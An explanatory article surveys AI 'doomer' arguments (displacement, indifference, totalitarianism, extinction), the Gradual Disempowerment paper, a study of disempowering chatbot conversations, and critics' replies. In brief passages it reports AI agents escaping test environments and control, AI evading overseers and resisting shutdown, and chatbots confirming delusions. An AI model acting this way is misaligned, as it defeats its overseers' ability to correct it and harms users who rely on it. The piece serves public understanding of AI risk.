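# AI doomer arguments: displacement, indifference to people, totalitarianism and extinction, and what critics reply

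## Who is called an AI doomer and what the four claims say

"AI doomer" is a label for someone who thinks that artificial intelligence has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Opponents use the label more often than the people it describes do, and often with contempt. People given the label make at least four warnings: that AI will push humans out of the economy and out of power, that it will act without regard for anyone's welfare, that it will let a ruler set up a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and that it will kill everyone. A person can accept one warning and reject the rest, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

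### The label

The word "doomer" caught on in 2005 at an internet message board about peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon reach its maximum and then fall. The etymologist Barry Popik found very few earlier uses. On 23 February 2005 a member of the board sorted its best-known writers into optimists, moderates and doomers, the last of whom thought it was "all over for the human race". A month later another member objected when an author called himself a doomer, arguing that nobody who thought effort was futile would have written a book and hundreds of posts. Hemenway (2010) reported in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism* that many in the peak-oil community disliked the name, but admitted that a lot of them did have an apocalyptic bent. People later applied the word to climate pessimists and to a 2018 internet cartoon of a young man who had stopped trying. It already suggested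 despair when AI risk became a public subject in 2023.

That suggestion doesn't fit the AI debate well, because hardly anyone in it has given up. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes three views that can get people called doomers. Many researchers and several heads of AI companies think extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small research group in Berkeley, think extinction is highly probable but still worth fighting. Few people hold the third, fatalist view that extinction is inevitable and resistance is pointless.

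Yudkowsky's near-certainty is also conditional, as in the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means a superhuman AI. On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, gave away a thousand copies and asked for "all hands on deck". This suggests they think the outcome can still be changed.

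Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind today's AI, is far from that view. In October 2026 he repeated a figure of 10 to 20% for extinction, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. He said he meant the figure to convey that the danger is real, not as a prediction, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton joined 400 scientists the same month in calling for a global body to contain AI. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, once feared that advanced AI might be uncontrollable by design, but had become more hopeful by January 2026, when Fortune (2026) interviewed him. His earlier essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, asked why rational colleagues with shared values disagree so strongly about existential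 risk, and argued for more humility.

So the label covers people whose estimates of the risk differ widely. They share something closer to a policy, since they want governments and companies to take the risk seriously and act before it is certain. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk whom AISafety.info cites, proposed four names for bands of probability from under 2% to over 80%, and separate names for views about whether and when to build such AI, but none of the names caught on.

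Political opponents made the word more pejorative. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, 2025). Many people thought AI progress was slowing at the time, and Sacks announced that the doomers had been wrong. In *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the introduction to a set of interviews published by Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the so-called doomers had not changed their minds. Many preferred to call themselves advocates of AI safety, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that the case had never been "about imminence". But within a year, after a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described extinction as a question for legislators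 and investors.

The press uses the word more loosely. Fortune (2026), writing about Sacks, describes the doomer mindset as the view that unconstrained AI will be a net negative for humanity, which would include many people who never think about extinction. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasted Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that sells AI, with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, wrote of "Doomer Dario". Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, wants much more work on AI safety but rejects the label and applies it to those who expect human-level AI soon. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, also distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

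The forum post *some reasons to not say doomer* argues against using the word because it turns a belief that someone might revise into a tribe they belong to, and because mostly outsiders apply it. People at a party also meant different things by it. These are good reasons to use the word carefully, but it is in general use and no replacement has caught on.

### The terms of the argument

An agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions and adjusts to the results. A program told to "get me to Lisbon by Friday" is an agent if it buys the ticket and rebooks when the airline cancels, while a chatbot that only lists flights is barely one. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk and criticise a considerable share of them for tying loss of control to consciousness, sentience or moral feeling. The criticism of those papers is fair,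 but the four claims don't require consciousness, because a system can pursue a goal whether or not it feels anything, as a chess program does when it plays to win.

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, including biochemistry, law, engineering and persuasion. A chess program doesn't qualify because it has that advantage only in chess.

One proposed route to it is an intelligence explosion, rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving its successors. Suppose human researchers need 24 months to produce a new generation of AI, that generation produces the next in 12, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + ..., which never exceeds 48 months however many generations there are. If each improvement is instead harder than the last, so that every generation takes 10% longer than the one before,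 the same loop produces no explosion. Much of the dispute about speed is over this ratio between the time one generation takes and the time the next takes.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI, or an institution, does what people want. A video site may set its software to maximise viewing time and end up serving clips that viewers later wish they had skipped. The software works as its makers specified but is misaligned with the viewers. Alignment therefore depends on whose wishes count. A surveillance system can be perfectly aligned with the police chief who runs it while completely misaligned with the people it watches.

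Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. That AI and one with the goal of curing malaria could both achieve more with extra computing power and money, and neither could pursue its goal after being switched off.

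The remaining terms describe outcomes. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors rebuilt. Disempowerment means that people are alive but can no longer direct resources or influence what happens to them. An adult under guardianship is in a similar position if he has food and a bed but someone else decides where he lives and what happens to his money. Lock-in is a political or social arrangement that people can no longer undo. A bad law would be locked in if its supporters controlled every future election and every soldier, but not while the next parliament could still repeal it.

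### The four claims

The displacement claim is that employers, armies and governments replace people with AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, and ordinary people lose the leverage they had when others needed their labour, taxes and military service. Machines may also outbid people for electricity and land. All of this can happen without anyone planning it. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, asked in its 2023 open letter, quoted by Bareis and colleagues, about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Bengio said, in remarks that Fortune repeated, that building machines much smarter than people, with goals of self-preservation, is like creating a competitor to humanity. An obvious reply is that people could own the machines, or tax them, and live well without working. The claim then depends on whether people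 whom nobody needs can keep their property and their votes.

The claim about indifference is that an AI could harm people without hating them. It would pursue a goal that gives human welfare little or no weight, and people would come to harm because they were in the way or because something they depend on was useful for something else. Hinton argues, in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, that present systems mainly aim to achieve whatever goal people give them, and that they may derive subgoals which make it useful to get rid of people. The blogger Sean Goedecke compares this with paving over an anthill to build a road. The analogy is imperfect because AI companies train their models to be considerate of people, whereas ants never trained the road builders. The disagreement is over whether that training still works when a model becomes far more capable or meets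 situations unlike those it trained on.

The claim about lasting totalitarianism concerns the danger from people who use AI to keep power. Dictators have always depended on other people to arrest, censor and shoot, and those people can refuse. In December 1989, the Romanian army changed sides and Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days. A ruler who replaced police, clerks and soldiers with AI systems would have much less to fear from refusal. Such systems could also watch everyone at once and keep following a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death. For an unshakeable dictatorship to become worldwide, a government or company would have to get so far ahead that no rival could hold out against it. This is the easiest part of the claim to doubt, since rivals would have AI too.

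The extinction claim is that nobody survives. Axios notes that people use "doom" as a catch-all for several versions of it, in which someone uses AI to make a biological weapon, an AI evades its overseers and resists shutdown, or AI improves itself faster than anyone can contain. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently without more robust alignment. If that happens, he says, "most people could die". This is weaker than the extinction claim, since he describes the deaths as possible and doesn't say everyone would die.

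Any one of these claims could be true without the others. People could lose their jobs and political influence to machines and still live long, comfortable lives. An indifferent AI might take the resources it needs and leave the rest of the planet alone. An obedient AI would serve a dictatorship better than a disobedient one. Even a perfectly obedient AI could cause extinction if the person giving the orders wanted a plague. A remedy for one danger may therefore worsen another. A method that made AI do exactly what its operator wants would remove most of the worry about indifference, but it would also help anyone planning a coup.

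### Four premises

Each claim depends on four premises. The capability premise is that AI will become able to do the harm. The motive or incentive premise is that an AI's goals, a ruler's ambition or market pressure will push towards it. The no-correction premise is that people will not notice and stop the harm in time. The severity premise is that the result will be permanent or fatal.

The claim that an indifferent AI kills everyone assumes a very capable AI, one that can overcome organised human resistance and reach people everywhere. Yudkowsky and colleagues recall that in 2025 AI agents began to automate software tasks that take programmers hours; by December 2026 the tasks often amount to a day or more of skilled work. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos showed state-level hacking ability, and that summer agents broke out of their test environments and into other companies'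 systems. These abilities are far short of what killing everyone would require, but they refute the reply that AI only produces text. They also make some of the academic criticism out of date. Bareis and colleagues found many bold and unsubstantiated claims in 81 papers, which they collected in September 2024.

The motive premise holds if a very capable agent's goals give too little weight to human life. Instrumental convergence is the usual reason for expecting that people would then be in its way. Someone who thinks training can make a model reliably care about people rejects this premise, even if they accept all the claims about capability.

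An obvious question about correction is why people wouldn't just switch the AI off. The events of summer 2026 partly support both sides. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began escaping control inside OpenAI in May, and the company did not admit it until the end of July. That was slow, but people did find out, and no one died. Hinton answers, in the 凤凰网 report, that an AI takeover would leave no second chance, so a record of late corrections is little comfort.

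Severity here means whether *everyone* dies, including people in remote villages and on submarines. The extinction claim is false if a few million people survive and can rebuild. It is also false if they survive under machines they cannot influence, but that would still be an existential catastrophe.

The scheme also helps to explain why people who accept the same story give such different odds. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who gives each step 90% ends at about 66%, while someone who gives each step 50% ends at about 6%. This calculation covers only one route to disaster, and adding others can only raise the total.

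Some objections apply to more of the four claims than others. If AI progress stopped for good well short of human ability, all four would be weakened, because each assumes highly capable AI. Proof that models can be made to care about people would weaken the claims about indifference but barely affect the one about dictatorship. Some criticism doesn't address any of the premises. Thelot compares the doomer scenario with religious prophecies of the end of the world, including the sequence of corruption, warning, tribulation and rescue, and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. The resemblance is real, and it is a reason to give less weight to the mere fact that many people are afraid, but it doesn't show that the warnings are wrong about what machines can do.

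## Gradual displacement: the 2025 paper on human disempowerment

The fullest statement of the displacement claim is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors published in January 2025. They describe a catastrophe in which AI improves steadily, firms and governments adopt it because it helps them, and people slowly lose influence over the institutions they live under. Most earlier work on AI catastrophe was instead about sudden events, in which somebody uses AI for an attack or an AI with the wrong goals seizes power. A version for machine-learning researchers, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at a leading conference the same year. In October 2026, CBS News introduced the idea to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

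David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors and a former team lead at Anthropic, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that people could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully followed its operator's goals. He estimated a 70 to 80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with the alignment of institutions more than with that of AI. Their argument has six steps:

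1. The economy, culture and the state are fairly well aligned with people at present, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and they also supply the work and thought without which the systems could not run.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
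4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one makes it worse in the others.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

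Most of the argument rests on the second claim. A government that wants a strong army and a full treasury needs healthy recruits and people who earn enough to pay tax, so it has a reason to build schools and hospitals even if no minister cares about children or the sick. An employer who despises his staff still has to pay them enough to keep them coming to work. If machines can fight, do the work and produce the income that governments tax, those reasons disappear. People then depend on goodwill and on whatever they can still enforce through votes and courts. It is hard to tell how much people are treated well now because they are needed and how much out of goodwill, because no modern country has been able to do without its people.

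The capability premise is that AI becomes better or cheaper than people at nearly all work, including making decisions. This is a high bar, but much lower than being able to defeat humanity in a conflict. The incentive premise is that ordinary competition leads people to use AI in place of human workers and decision-makers.

### The economy

Earlier machines replaced particular kinds of work, and the workers they displaced could usually move to another kind. Kulveit and colleagues call AI a "unique disruptor" because it could compete with people in almost all kinds of work at once, including any new jobs that appear.

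In the first step, employers replace workers with AI, because a firm that keeps expensive staff loses customers to one that doesn't. Labour receives about 60% of income, according to the paper, and most households live mainly on their wages. As wages shrink, households spend less and have less influence over what firms make. Firms then sell more to those who have money, who may be governments, owners of capital and other firms. The economy could grow quickly while a shrinking part of it made things that ordinary people use.

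Replacing workers also removes a check inside the firm, because an engineer can refuse to sign a false safety report or take it to a newspaper. Managers face pressure to be replaced too, since a company whose investment committee meets once a month will struggle against one whose software decides in seconds. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, thinks today's AI agents are too unreliable for a takeover, but expects that making them reliable will usually involve rebuilding human work around them. He worries more about this rebuilding than about a rebellion. A hospital that has redesigned its records, shifts and training around AI can't easily go back to working without it.

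### Culture

In the paper, culture includes art, news, religion, customs and political ideas. Until now, all of these have needed human minds to spread. A sect whose members stop eating dies out, and so does a fashion that everybody hates. This ties culture to human welfare, though very loosely, as centuries of religious war show.

AI can now write articles, recommend them and summarise them for other AI systems. Ideas could therefore spread because they suit AI systems or hold attention, whether or not they benefit the people who encounter them. AI can also produce new variants far faster than people can learn which ones to distrust. A companion chatbot tuned to keep users talking could exploit their loneliness even if nobody intended to harm them.

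The claim about culture is the hardest part of the argument to test. People have never agreed on whether their culture serves them, and no measure of this exists that is comparable to wages or votes. The mechanism is plausible, but it is hard to say how the world would look different if the claim were wrong.

### The state

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and people have often used that need to win rights. If AI companies pay most of the tax, and AI systems do most of the policing and paperwork, a government loses much less by ignoring its citizens. AI may also make government more efficient, which makes the change attractive. Laws that AI drafts and applies could become too complex for anyone to follow without AI. All this could happen while elections continue, and it doesn't require a coup or a would-be dictator.

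Oil states are a rough comparison. Saudi Arabia and Qatar draw much of their revenue from oil and gas, tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government, but they also pay for health care and schools. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Political scientists disagree about whether, and how much, oil makes countries less democratic. The comparison suggests that a state can provide for people whose taxes it doesn't need, and that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they were in place before it. But it can't settle the matter, because Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials, and the paper is about a state that doesn't need them.

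### How the three systems affect each other

People usually repair one system by using another. Voters regulate a harmful industry, customers boycott a company that corrupts politicians, and journalists expose both. Kulveit and colleagues defend the no-correction premise by arguing that this stops working if all three checks weaken together. Suppose AI companies pay most of a country's taxes. They can also pay for campaigns and own the media, so the law begins to favour them, which speeds up automation and leaves fewer workers who could strike. Meanwhile, the public learns about these changes from AI-written news. A government that tried to protect human jobs would also have to worry about rival countries that did not.

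Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" account of AI risk, also from 2025, is similar, but in it institutions break down, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think they may keep working very well but no longer for people. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises Kasirzadeh's account as a "boiling frog" story, in which many individually survivable harms wear down a society's resilience until a sequence of failures makes it collapse irreversibly. Kasirzadeh calls the combination a "perfect storm" and lists its parts under the acronym MISTER: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

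### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of resources and influence, though their lives may become more comfortable. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer get what they need, for instance because machines outbid them for land and energy.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and households receive 60. Some decades later it produces 2,000 and they receive 120. They can buy twice as much, but their share has fallen from 60% to 6%, and someone or something else controls the other 94%. If they instead receive only 30 units, and food and electricity cost more than before, the disempowerment is absolute.

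The severity premise is much easier to accept for the absolute case. Many people would take a comfortable life with little influence, which is roughly what most people in history would have hoped for. This loss of influence would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent and prevented humanity from achieving most of what it could have, or if it led to the absolute case. Kulveit and colleagues think it could lead to the absolute case, since people who have lost their influence have no way to defend their comfort.

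### Signs in chatbot use

If the argument is right, the early stages of disempowerment should be visible before it is complete. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for one of these stages in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two worked at Anthropic.

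They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. They looked mainly for conversations that *could* have this effect, since a transcript seldom reveals what somebody truly values. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales, and checked the moderate and severe cases for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who later expressed regret.

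| Type of distortion | Example of a severe case | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot's moral guidance | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in many parts of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

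The worst category therefore covers about one conversation in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it, and the summaries include the phrase "it wasn't me".

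In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not say why. More vulnerable people may have begun to leave ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide.

The study covers only one company's product for one week, and it looks at each conversation separately, so it misses anyone who regretted a decision and never told the chatbot. The raters were themselves Claude models, although more than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. Most importantly, the study measures something much smaller than the paper's subject. A man who lets a chatbot write his break-up message can still vote, strike and spend his wages. Sharma and colleagues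 suggest a connection: teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the people in those teams have handed over their judgement, important work will reflect human values less. The conversations don't test this hypothesis, but they do show that some people willingly give up judgement and approve of the result at the time, so user complaints may be a poor warning sign.

Lost skills matter for the same reason. People who want to take a task back from AI must still be able to do it, though losing a skill is harmless as long as nobody needs it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites three randomised trials in which participants worked on fractions or reading passages with an AI assistant that the experimenters then removed without warning. In the fractions task, those participants solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people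 who had never had the assistant.

### Workers' share of income

The other early sign is a fall in the share of income that people earn by working. Employees' pay and benefits now make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, down from a peak around 1970.

This figure and the paper's 60% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that workers have lost ten percentage points since January 2025. Estimates of the labour share near 60% generally count part of what self-employed people earn as pay for their work, while the American figure counts only employees' pay. Gross domestic income also includes money that replaces worn-out equipment and some taxes on production, which many labour-share estimates leave out.

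The share fell, as the paper predicts, but the figure doesn't show that AI caused the fall. The share falls whenever profits grow faster than pay, even if every worker keeps a job and gets a rise. It had also been drifting down for decades before chatbots existed. A fall of many percentage points within a few years would be much better evidence if it were largest in the occupations where AI does the most work, and if pay in those occupations fell too.

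### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, published the most detailed critique in August 2026. He thinks that gradual scenarios improve on the older ones because they take account of economics, politics and culture, but he complains that the people in them hardly do anything. Kasirzadeh describes only feedback that makes the danger worse, and so do Kulveit and colleagues. For example, job losses reduce people's influence, which leads to more job losses. But job losses could also lead to anger, strikes, a change of government and fewer job losses. Engineers call this negative feedback, and it is how a thermostat works. Jedlička says that leaving it out makes the scenarios technologically deterministic, meaning that they treat society as passively shaped by technology.

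He names several social processes that could change the course of events. One is interpretation, since people respond to what they believe is happening. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because everyone withdraws their money. If workers blame AI for layoffs that bad management caused, the political effect is much the same as if AI had caused them. A forecast of disempowerment could also alarm enough people to prevent it.

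Another is organised conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Since then, opponents of AI have held hunger strikes and tried to poison the data that models learn from. The people now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička imagines two hostile blocs, "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the industry and radicals who have lost work or independence to it.

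Countries also differ. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection and social security, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States relies largely on voluntary rules. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results, whereas Kulveit and colleagues write of a "global and permanent" loss. Individuals may also react to AI in opposite ways. Some will become attached to it, while others will experience what psychologists call reactance, an urge to win back a freedom they feel is under threat.

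Jedlička calls the possible result a "social singularity". It is the point at which the expectation of very powerful AI changes society so much that it redirects the technology, perhaps before that AI exists.

This critique identifies a real gap in the no-correction premise. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring disempowerment, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's, but they don't treat these as steps that people in the scenario would probably take anyway. They discount revolt because they expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it. The point about national differences also affects how severe the outcome would be, since a catastrophe that spares several large countries may not be permanent.

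But Jedlička shows only that resistance is likely, not that it would succeed. The machine-breakers lost, and he accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, that the gradual scenario could hold for a long time before any upheaval, and that humanity's past escapes are no guarantee against a cognitively superior AI. His framework doesn't cover when resistance succeeds. Path dependence, one of the processes he describes, can also work against his argument. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled the standard width of railway track, and an early decision to run tax offices or power grids on AI could be just as hard to reverse.

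The screenwriters had leverage because studios couldn't make their programmes without them. If a studio could replace every writer, a strike would do it no harm. The central mechanism of *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore applies to resistance too, and resistance should be most effective early on and weaken as replacement proceeds. This makes Jedlička's objection strong for the next several years but weaker for the world the paper focuses on.

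Chin and colleagues describe a case that can be read in the same two ways. The payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, and the company cut back hiring. Service got worse, particularly in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that the cuts had gone too far and promised to hire people again. This is the negative feedback that Jedlička has in mind. But it happened because the AI was worse than the people it replaced. If the AI had been better, customers would have had no reason to complain, and the 700 jobs would have stayed lost.

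### Votes, law and ownership

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, have more confidence in existing institutions. They propose a new kind of company, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans, so that courts could trace what an AI did and punish it by taking its assets. To the objection that such companies would hasten gradual disempowerment by building up wealth under AI management, they reply that automation will produce profits anyway, and that without a change in the law there is a good chance these will go to a few AI developers. Governments can tax the new companies, they argue, and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everybody. They also write that "humans will retain the power to vote", and that voters could ban AI from critical sectors or let an AI company grow only as it proves trustworthy.

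Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes will still change much, even if people keep them. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how this could happen. Governments facing one crisis after another hand decisions to fast AI systems, the officials who could have judged those decisions leave or lose the skill, and elected representatives end up approving recommendations they can't assess. In his simulation the loss becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. These numbers deserve little weight because they come from equations he wrote himself, not from data about any government. The sequence he describes is still a coherent answer to the claim that voting is enough.

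Chin and colleagues describe a small case in which approval became a formality but outsiders still corrected the result. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea used a slogan that many Koreans took as mockery of the democracy movement and its 1980 massacre. The company's internal inquiry reportedly traced the slogan to a generative AI tool. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and somebody reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval. Customers then organised a boycott, and the chief executive lost his job. Customers can punish a company because it needs their money, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to shrink too.

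Owning assets might protect people who can no longer live on wages. Pensioners already live without working, and governments protect their savings and seek their votes. People with shares in AI companies could live without working at any age. But many people own almost nothing and would be left out unless governments gave them a stake. Shareholders would also depend on the state, because a share is only a claim that courts and police agree to enforce. And today's workers have their own reason to keep pensions safe, because they expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows how secure property would be if almost all its owners were people the economy and the government didn't need.

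Votes and regulation are answers to the no-correction premise. Taxes and redistribution mainly address the severity premise, and they work better against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment, since a monthly payment buys food but gives the recipient no say over who sets its size. Both would be most useful if people established them soon. A constitutional right to a share of AI profits, for example, has a better chance if people secure it while governments still depend on workers than if they ask for it afterwards.

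### Control without controlling the machines

Chin and colleagues question what people would be losing. They define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. By this definition, people can be in control without directing the systems they rely on. Few of us could supervise a power station or a payments network, but we can heat our homes and pay our rent. Control also comes at different levels, so people may lose it over lower-level matters and still have it over what they care about most. As an example of humanity as a whole being in control, Chin and colleagues cite the ozone layer. Scientists detected the damage, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. If people could still set and reach goals like this in a world that AI mostly ran, losing direct control over AI wouldn't be a catastrophe.

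This is an objection to the severity premise, and it narrows the set of outcomes that count as disasters. It doesn't refute *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is also about people's power to influence outcomes rather than their command of particular machines. Chin and colleagues accept that many small and often reasonable decisions to delegate could add up to an irreversible loss. Their definition of control also includes setting goals, so people who received everything they needed but could no longer change their society's direction would have only half of it.

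A more radical objection is that people will lose control but that this need not be bad. If AI systems can have experiences, a flourishing civilisation of them might be worth a great deal, and a preference for biological minds over silicon ones may be arbitrary. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* concedes that a planned succession "doesn't automatically have to mean doom", but replies that a good outcome would be very hard to arrange and looks especially unlikely if people lose control by accident. The objection also depends on AI systems having experiences and lives worth living, and nothing in the competitive process that Kulveit and colleagues describe selects for either. A firm that replaces its staff to save money wants cheap, reliable work, whether or not the machines doing it feel anything.

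## Data centres, electricity and land: could machines crowd people out?

How well people can live on savings or a government payment depends on prices. If the owners of machines could pay more for land and electricity than ordinary households can, food and heating might become unaffordable even while the economy grew. Kulveit and colleagues list this as one of the routes to absolute disempowerment.

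Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is often quoted as saying that solar panels and data centres will probably cover the entire surface of the Earth. People usually trace the remark to his conversations with the film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei, which appear in her documentary *iHuman* and took place between 2016 and 2019, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. On a later podcast, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a one-gigawatt data centre under construction in Texas and guessed that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time", though he added that he didn't know, according to The Daily Grail.

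### Horses and tractors

The usual historical comparison is with horses. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution, points out that for nearly 6,000 years economic growth meant more work for horses. The early Industrial Revolution increased demand for them, although some people feared that canals, railways or even bicycles would make them obsolete. Railways carried so much more traffic than coaches and wagons had that moving people and goods to and from the stations took more horses than before.

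Then engines became better than horses at almost everything. American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 4.1 million in 1954, according to government figures in Southeast AgNet (2026), while the number of tractors rose from 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million. By 1970 the United States had about 3 million horses, ponies and donkeys.

Horses lost their land as well as their work. Each farm horse needed about three acres of cropland for feed. Feeding American horses and mules took some 93 million acres in 1915, roughly a quarter of harvested cropland, but only 5 million by 1960. Once a tractor could do the ploughing, a farmer who kept a horse gave up whatever else those three acres could have earned. Lowenstein stresses that this could happen without anyone disliking horses. People were fond of them and still keep many for pleasure, but they were not fond enough to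 keep that much land set aside for them.

The comparison with horses shows that thousands of years of gains from technology don't guarantee further gains, but it doesn't show that people will decline as horses did. Horses owned nothing and couldn't vote, and their owners decided how many foals to breed. A farmer may get rich by selling a field to a data-centre company. The analogy fits best if people have already lost their property and political power, or if nobody controls the machines.

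### Electricity use today

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the standard estimates. Its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's total. Data centres' use grew by 17% that year, and by 50% in those built mainly for AI. Total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. That is slightly more than Japan uses, as the IEA noted when it first published the forecast. In the United States, data centres would account for almost half of the growth in electricity demand up to 2030.

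Efficiency gains have not held down AI's total electricity use. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, and if AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh. But the number of AI users keeps rising, and they ask more of it. Making a video or having an AI agent carry out a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

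### How long growth would have to last

The world generates roughly 32,000 TWh of electricity a year, 66 times what data centres used in 2025. At 17% growth a year, their use would double about every 4.4 years and match the world's current generation in about 27 years.

Supplying that much from solar power would take little land. 32,000 TWh a year is an average of 3.65 million megawatts. A solar farm yields about 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night and all seasons. The farms would therefore cover about 365,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Germany and about a quarter of 1% of the world's land. The table shows what happens if growth then continues at the same rate.

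| Solar farms for data centres cover | Electricity use compared with 2025 | Doublings from 2025 | Year reached at 17% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% of land (equal to all electricity generated now) | 66 times | 6 | 2052 |
| An area equal to all the world's cropland | 2,900 times | 11.5 | 2076 |
| All land | 27,000 times | 14.7 | 2090 |
| The entire surface, including oceans | 92,000 times | 16.5 | 2098 |

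On these assumptions, Sutskever's picture would come true within the lifetime of some people alive today. But that result depends almost entirely on assuming that growth never slows. If the growth rate instead fell by one percentage point a year, from 16% in 2026 to 1% in 2041, and then to zero, electricity use would level off at about 1,760 TWh. Solar farms to supply it would fit into an area slightly smaller than Wales.

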